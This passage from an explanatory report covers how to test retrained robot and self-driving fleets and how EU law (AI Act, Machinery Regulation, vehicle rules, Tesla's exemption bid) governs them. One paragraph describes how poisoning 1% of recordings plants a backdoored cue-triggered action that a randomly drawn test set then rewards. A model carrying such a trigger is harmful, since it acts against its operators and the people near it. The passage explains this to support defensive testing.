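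A developer who stops testing early can miss regressions. After 300 scenarios, the developer would know that the new model was better on average, but would have seen only about six of the 20 negative flips. It seems best to use a sequential test for expensive trials of overall performance and still run every safety scenario.

### Testing in generated video

Another way to save robot time is to test policies in a simulator that has learned to generate video, like the one Tesla uses for driving. Nobody has to build the scene by hand, and unlike a replayed recording, the generated video responds to the new model's actions.

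Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested this with the company's video generator, Veo. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks, all with a two-armed robot. The simulator was good at predicting which policies would do better than others, including when the team edited the scenes to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds.

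That is useful for choosing between policies, but predicting regressions is harder. Suppose a simulator gives the right result for each model on 95% of scenarios, with independent errors, and a developer uses it on the 1,000 scenarios in the table. It would report an improvement of 3.6 points, close to the true 4, and about 62 negative flips. Only 18 of those flips would be real, because the simulator's errors on the 830 scenarios that both models handle correctly outnumber the true regressions. The developer could run real trials on only those 62 scenarios, which is much less work than testing all 1,000, but would miss two of the regressions.

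Simulators can also leave out the causes of real failures. In Duan and colleagues' cube-stacking study, federated training did as well as pooled training in simulation, where every site used the same virtual robot. It did much worse on the real arms, which differed in calibration.

### Test data with the same flaws as the training data

The easiest way to get test scenarios is to set aside some of the fleet's own recordings. A random sample of them will have the same skew as the training set. The mix of recordings can also change with the seasons. Waymo dated its release 20 August, and drives recorded in June and July would have included few school buses. Waymo may well have tested with older recordings, but a suite built only from recent ones would probably have missed the fault.

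A random split can also put nearly identical examples in both the training and test sets. If a robot records 50 attempts in the same bin on the same afternoon, and 40 go into training and 10 into the test, a model can score well by memorizing that bin. Splitting by day, robot or site avoids this.

Poisoned data can also make a backdoored model score higher than a clean one. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of a fleet's recordings to pair a cue with an action the attacker chose, and the developer sets aside 10,000 recordings at random for testing. About 100 of them will contain the cue, with the attacker's action stored as the right answer. The test will mark the backdoored model right on those 100 and a clean model wrong. If the two are otherwise equally good, the backdoored model will score one percentage point higher, and a developer who trusts the score will choose it.

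Shared labelling errors work the same way. If the remote assistant's "No" were stored as the correct answer for the January bus, a test based on it would penalise a model for correctly staying still.

An independent test set breaks this link if its recordings and labels both come from outside the loop. A separate team could stage the scenes, record them with its own cameras and decide in advance what the machine should do. Evidence from other organisations is even harder to contaminate. Austin's bus cameras, which belong to the school district's enforcement programme, recorded violations from the first weeks of term. The first event Waymo linked to its fault was on 22 September.

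The car-park data could have served this purpose if Waymo had divided it by bus, for example by training on five buses and testing on the other two. Waymo has not published how it used the data. Tests of light patterns would mainly show whether the software recognises a bus's signals, but the recalled software could stop for a bus and then drive off because it calculated that the car was in the way. A suite therefore needs to test both whether the software recognises the signals and whether the car stays stopped.

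Testing at held-out sites shows how well the model works in a place that supplied no training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a similar test with individual machines, using two robots that had collected none of the data. A supplier with ten warehouses could train on nine and test at the tenth, then repeat this for each warehouse in turn. That takes ten training runs, and the released model, trained on all ten warehouses, is not exactly the same as any of those tested. Permanently holding out one site takes fewer runs, but the robots there then have to use a model that has never learned from their own work.

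A test also becomes less independent with use. When a model fails, engineers collect similar examples and train on them, and after a few rounds they have fitted the model to the test. A supplier can keep a second set of scenarios that the training team never sees, run it only before a release, and report just the number of failures. If that number is too high, someone has to look at the failed scenarios to fix the model, and the supplier must then replace those scenarios.

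## What European law asks of robots that keep learning

In most of the cases so far, companies decided for themselves how to check their data and test their models. European Union law makes some of these checks compulsory. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has the most specific rules on training data. But those rules never applied directly to cars, and after an amendment in July 2026 they no longer apply directly to warehouse arms either. Both have their own product laws, which regulate the machine and its software in detail but contain much less about training data.

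### The AI Act's rules on data

The rules apply to AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), marks the recent changes.

Under Article 10, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also take account of the geographical and functional setting in which people will use the system. A supplier that trained a robot only in Californian warehouses and sold it in Finland would have to consider whether the differences between the two settings mattered. But the article sets no minimum amount of local data, and a dataset can be representative overall while barely covering a rare situation, like the wedged boxes in the invented fleet.

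Article 15(4) of the Act covers systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The robots that stopped gripping padded envelopes near the corner were in such a loop, because they then collected no data showing that the grip worked.

It is unclear whether a typical fleet "continues to learn" in the legal sense. Each robot runs a fixed model, and the supplier trains the next one on its own computers. A supplier could therefore argue that every release is a new product version and that no robot learns after sale. It seems more sensible to read the phrase as covering such fleets, because the robots' actions still determine the next training set. No court has had to decide, because the article does not apply yet.

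Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, such as by poisoning a public model. The paragraph begins with attacks by "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear whether it covers insiders. A customer's employee who has permission to control a robot and deliberately records bad demonstrations may not count as one.

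### Which machines these articles reach, and when

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. The AI Act then applies in full to medical devices, toys and other products covered by the laws in Section A of its first annex. Only a few of its articles apply to cars and other products under Section B, and Articles 10 and 15 are not among them.

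The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. To replace the direct rules for machinery, the European Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, including Articles 10 and 15. For cars, the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules.

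| Machine | How Articles 10 and 15 reach it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot that needs outside assessment | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Shop robot that recognises customers' emotions | Directly, through the Act's separate list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Warehouse arm with a high-risk learned safety function | Through new requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse arm whose learned software has no safety role | Probably not at all | – |
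| Car | Through future vehicle rules | No deadline |

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A picking policy is meant to improve efficiency, so whether it is excluded could depend on where the robot works. A bad grip could drop a heavy box on a nearby worker, but it would endanger nobody if a fence kept people away from the arm.

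Systems on sale before these dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals, which explain the law's aims, selling one unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Neither the recitals nor the articles settle whether retraining on new data is a significant change of design. If it isn't, a supplier could sell its first surgical robot in July 2028 and retrain the model for years without having to meet Article 10.

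### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse arms, but not cars or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. A company that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so Amazon would have to meet the requirements for any new Robin arm it put into service in the EU.

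The Regulation has special rules for "self-evolving" behaviour. If a machine uses machine learning with such behaviour to perform a safety function, such as stopping when a person comes near, the manufacturer must involve an independent assessor, called a notified body, before selling it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards it can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

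The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only machines that change their own behaviour while they work, which would exclude an arm that receives a fixed model every month. On a broader reading, it would include that arm, because the arm and its supplier's training program form one evolving system. A supplier of learned safety functions would be wise to ask a notified body early, because the answer determines whether the supplier can assess the product alone.

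The rules on "protection against corruption" require the manufacturer to identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software. These rules clearly cover someone who replaces the model on a robot. It is less clear whether they cover someone who poisons recordings on the supplier's server, because the requirements concern the design of the machine. A separate rule requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Such attempts could include poisoning, but the rule doesn't mention training data.

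A later software change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements. Most retraining will probably not count as such a change, because a supplier that sells an arm with monthly updates has planned them, and a new model rarely makes an extra guard necessary. The definition leaves open how specific the plan has to be. A plan to retrain the model every month might be enough, or the supplier might have to set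 limits on what the new models may do.

### One monthly update to a warehouse arm

Suppose a supplier starts selling a picking arm in February 2027. Fifty European warehouses buy it, and the supplier retrains one picking policy each month on recordings from all of them. A separate safety controller, which has no learned parts, limits the arm's speed and stops it when a laser scanner detects a person.

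Before the first sale, the manufacturer must assess the risks and prepare technical documentation, which it must keep for at least ten years. According to the recitals, the risk assessment should also cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees. After each update, the arm must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and it must keep evidence of the change. If the update includes safety software, a log of the versions must be available for five years.

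None of these duties clearly requires the supplier to record which warehouses' data went into each picking policy, although the supplier needs that record to trace a fault or roll back safely. The Commission's new requirements may make the record mandatory in 2028, but probably only for high-risk systems.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to different changes.

| Change | Substantial modification? | New assessment? |
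|---|---|---|
| The policy prefers different grips | Probably not | No |
| The policy swings heavy boxes over a walkway, and the arm needs a new light curtain connected to its safety controls | Yes, unless the supplier planned for it | Yes, but the supplier can normally do it alone |
| The supplier adds a learned person detector that can stop the arm | Depends on the original plan and the added risk | Yes, by a notified body, if the detector is "self-evolving" |
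| A customer retrains the policy in a way the supplier did not foresee | Only if it adds a risk that needs new protection | If so, the customer is responsible for it |

Suppose a broken scale at one warehouse records heavy boxes as light ones, and the next policy makes the arms at all 50 sites grip heavy boxes too weakly. The Regulation requires manufacturers to pay particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping what it holds. But the supplier planned the update and the arm needs no new guard, so the bad policy could go out without a new assessment. Once the supplier has reason to believe that its arms no longer meet the requirements, it must correct them, and it must inform the authorities if people are at risk, but boxes may already have fallen by then.

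Some of the checks in earlier sections would remain voluntary. No one would have to check whether a new policy fails more often at one small warehouse, as long as the failures don't endanger anyone. Comparing the sites' shares of the training data and trying to plant a harmless backdoor would also be optional. A supplier may still run these checks because its customers would notice the failures.

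### Software updates for cars

Cars in the EU have to meet UN Regulation 156 on software updates. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, identify the cars it suits, and assess whether it affects any approved function. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require new tests.

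This works well when an update changes a known function, such as braking strength. A retrained driving network may change thousands of decisions slightly without changing any approved limit, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether that matters. The regulation requires suitable methods for verifying software but has no specific rules on training data. If an installation fails, the car must restore the old version or enter a safe state, but this doesn't help if a badly trained model installs correctly.

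### Tesla's application for an exemption

UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver remains responsible. A manufacturer whose technology does not fit such rules can apply for approval under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. It must explain the conflict and show that the new technology is at least as safe. One country can then grant provisional approval, which other countries may recognise, while the Commission decides on approval for the whole EU.

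In its application, Tesla argued that its network does not fit "rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it learns from human driving and chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization". Tesla requested five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres without reminding drivers to hold the wheel, on highways and on other roads, if a camera can watch the driver. The other three would let the car start manoeuvres when the driver seems inattentive, corner harder than the regulation allows, and exceed the detected speed limit in some traffic.

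Tesla's argument from learning is only partly convincing. A programmer can put a fixed speed limit on the output of a learned network, as on any other software. Most of the requested exemptions concern what the car may do, and a hand-coded system would need them too. Tesla is more convincing when it argues that limits on individual movements could prevent the network from taking a safe action it has learned, such as a sharp swerve around a pedestrian.

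Tesla's main evidence is its North American record. Cars using the system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla cautions that this is an association and doesn't prove that the system caused the difference. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests of single situations on fixed European routes. It reports a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events, although the car failed about 77 of 6,974 roundabout tests.

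None of this directly covers the next retrained model. The collision figures combine all the software versions that customers used in 2025, while the approval would apply to cars that receive later versions. The evidence may be a good guide to how well Tesla develops software, but a version trained on a bad batch of data could still be worse than earlier ones. Outsiders also cannot examine the full case. Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

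The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system first. In April, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected to the possibility that a closed committee would approve it across the EU on the basis of one national decision (*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, 2026). By October, seven other countries had approved it, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026).

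A central issue was how far the car could exceed the speed limit. The original Dutch approval allowed up to 50% over the detected limit, or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h road. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Germany agreed to support Tesla with a 10% margin, and that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving after the German transport ministry called the old name misleading. In November, RDW approved the lower margin at Tesla's request (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

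EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The committee did not plan to vote on Tesla's FSD at its October meeting, according to *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of states backing FSD to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). As of early December, a vote was possible on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

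### Approval before sale and recall after it

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect, as in the Tesla and Waymo cases. Europe also has recalls, so the main difference is that it requires approval before sale. The best argument for approval is that a recall usually comes after the public has been exposed to the fault, and rare harm can take years to show up in the figures. Under approval, the manufacturer must produce evidence first, and an authority can demand a change such as Tesla's lower speed margin before millions of cars have the system. The best argument for relying on recalls is that they apply to whatever version is on the road, even if the fleet has replaced the approved software within weeks. Tests before sale also miss some faults, and waiting for approval delays safety improvements. For a fleet that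 retrains monthly, approval would be much more useful if it also covered how the company checks each new model, and if authorities could see the results.
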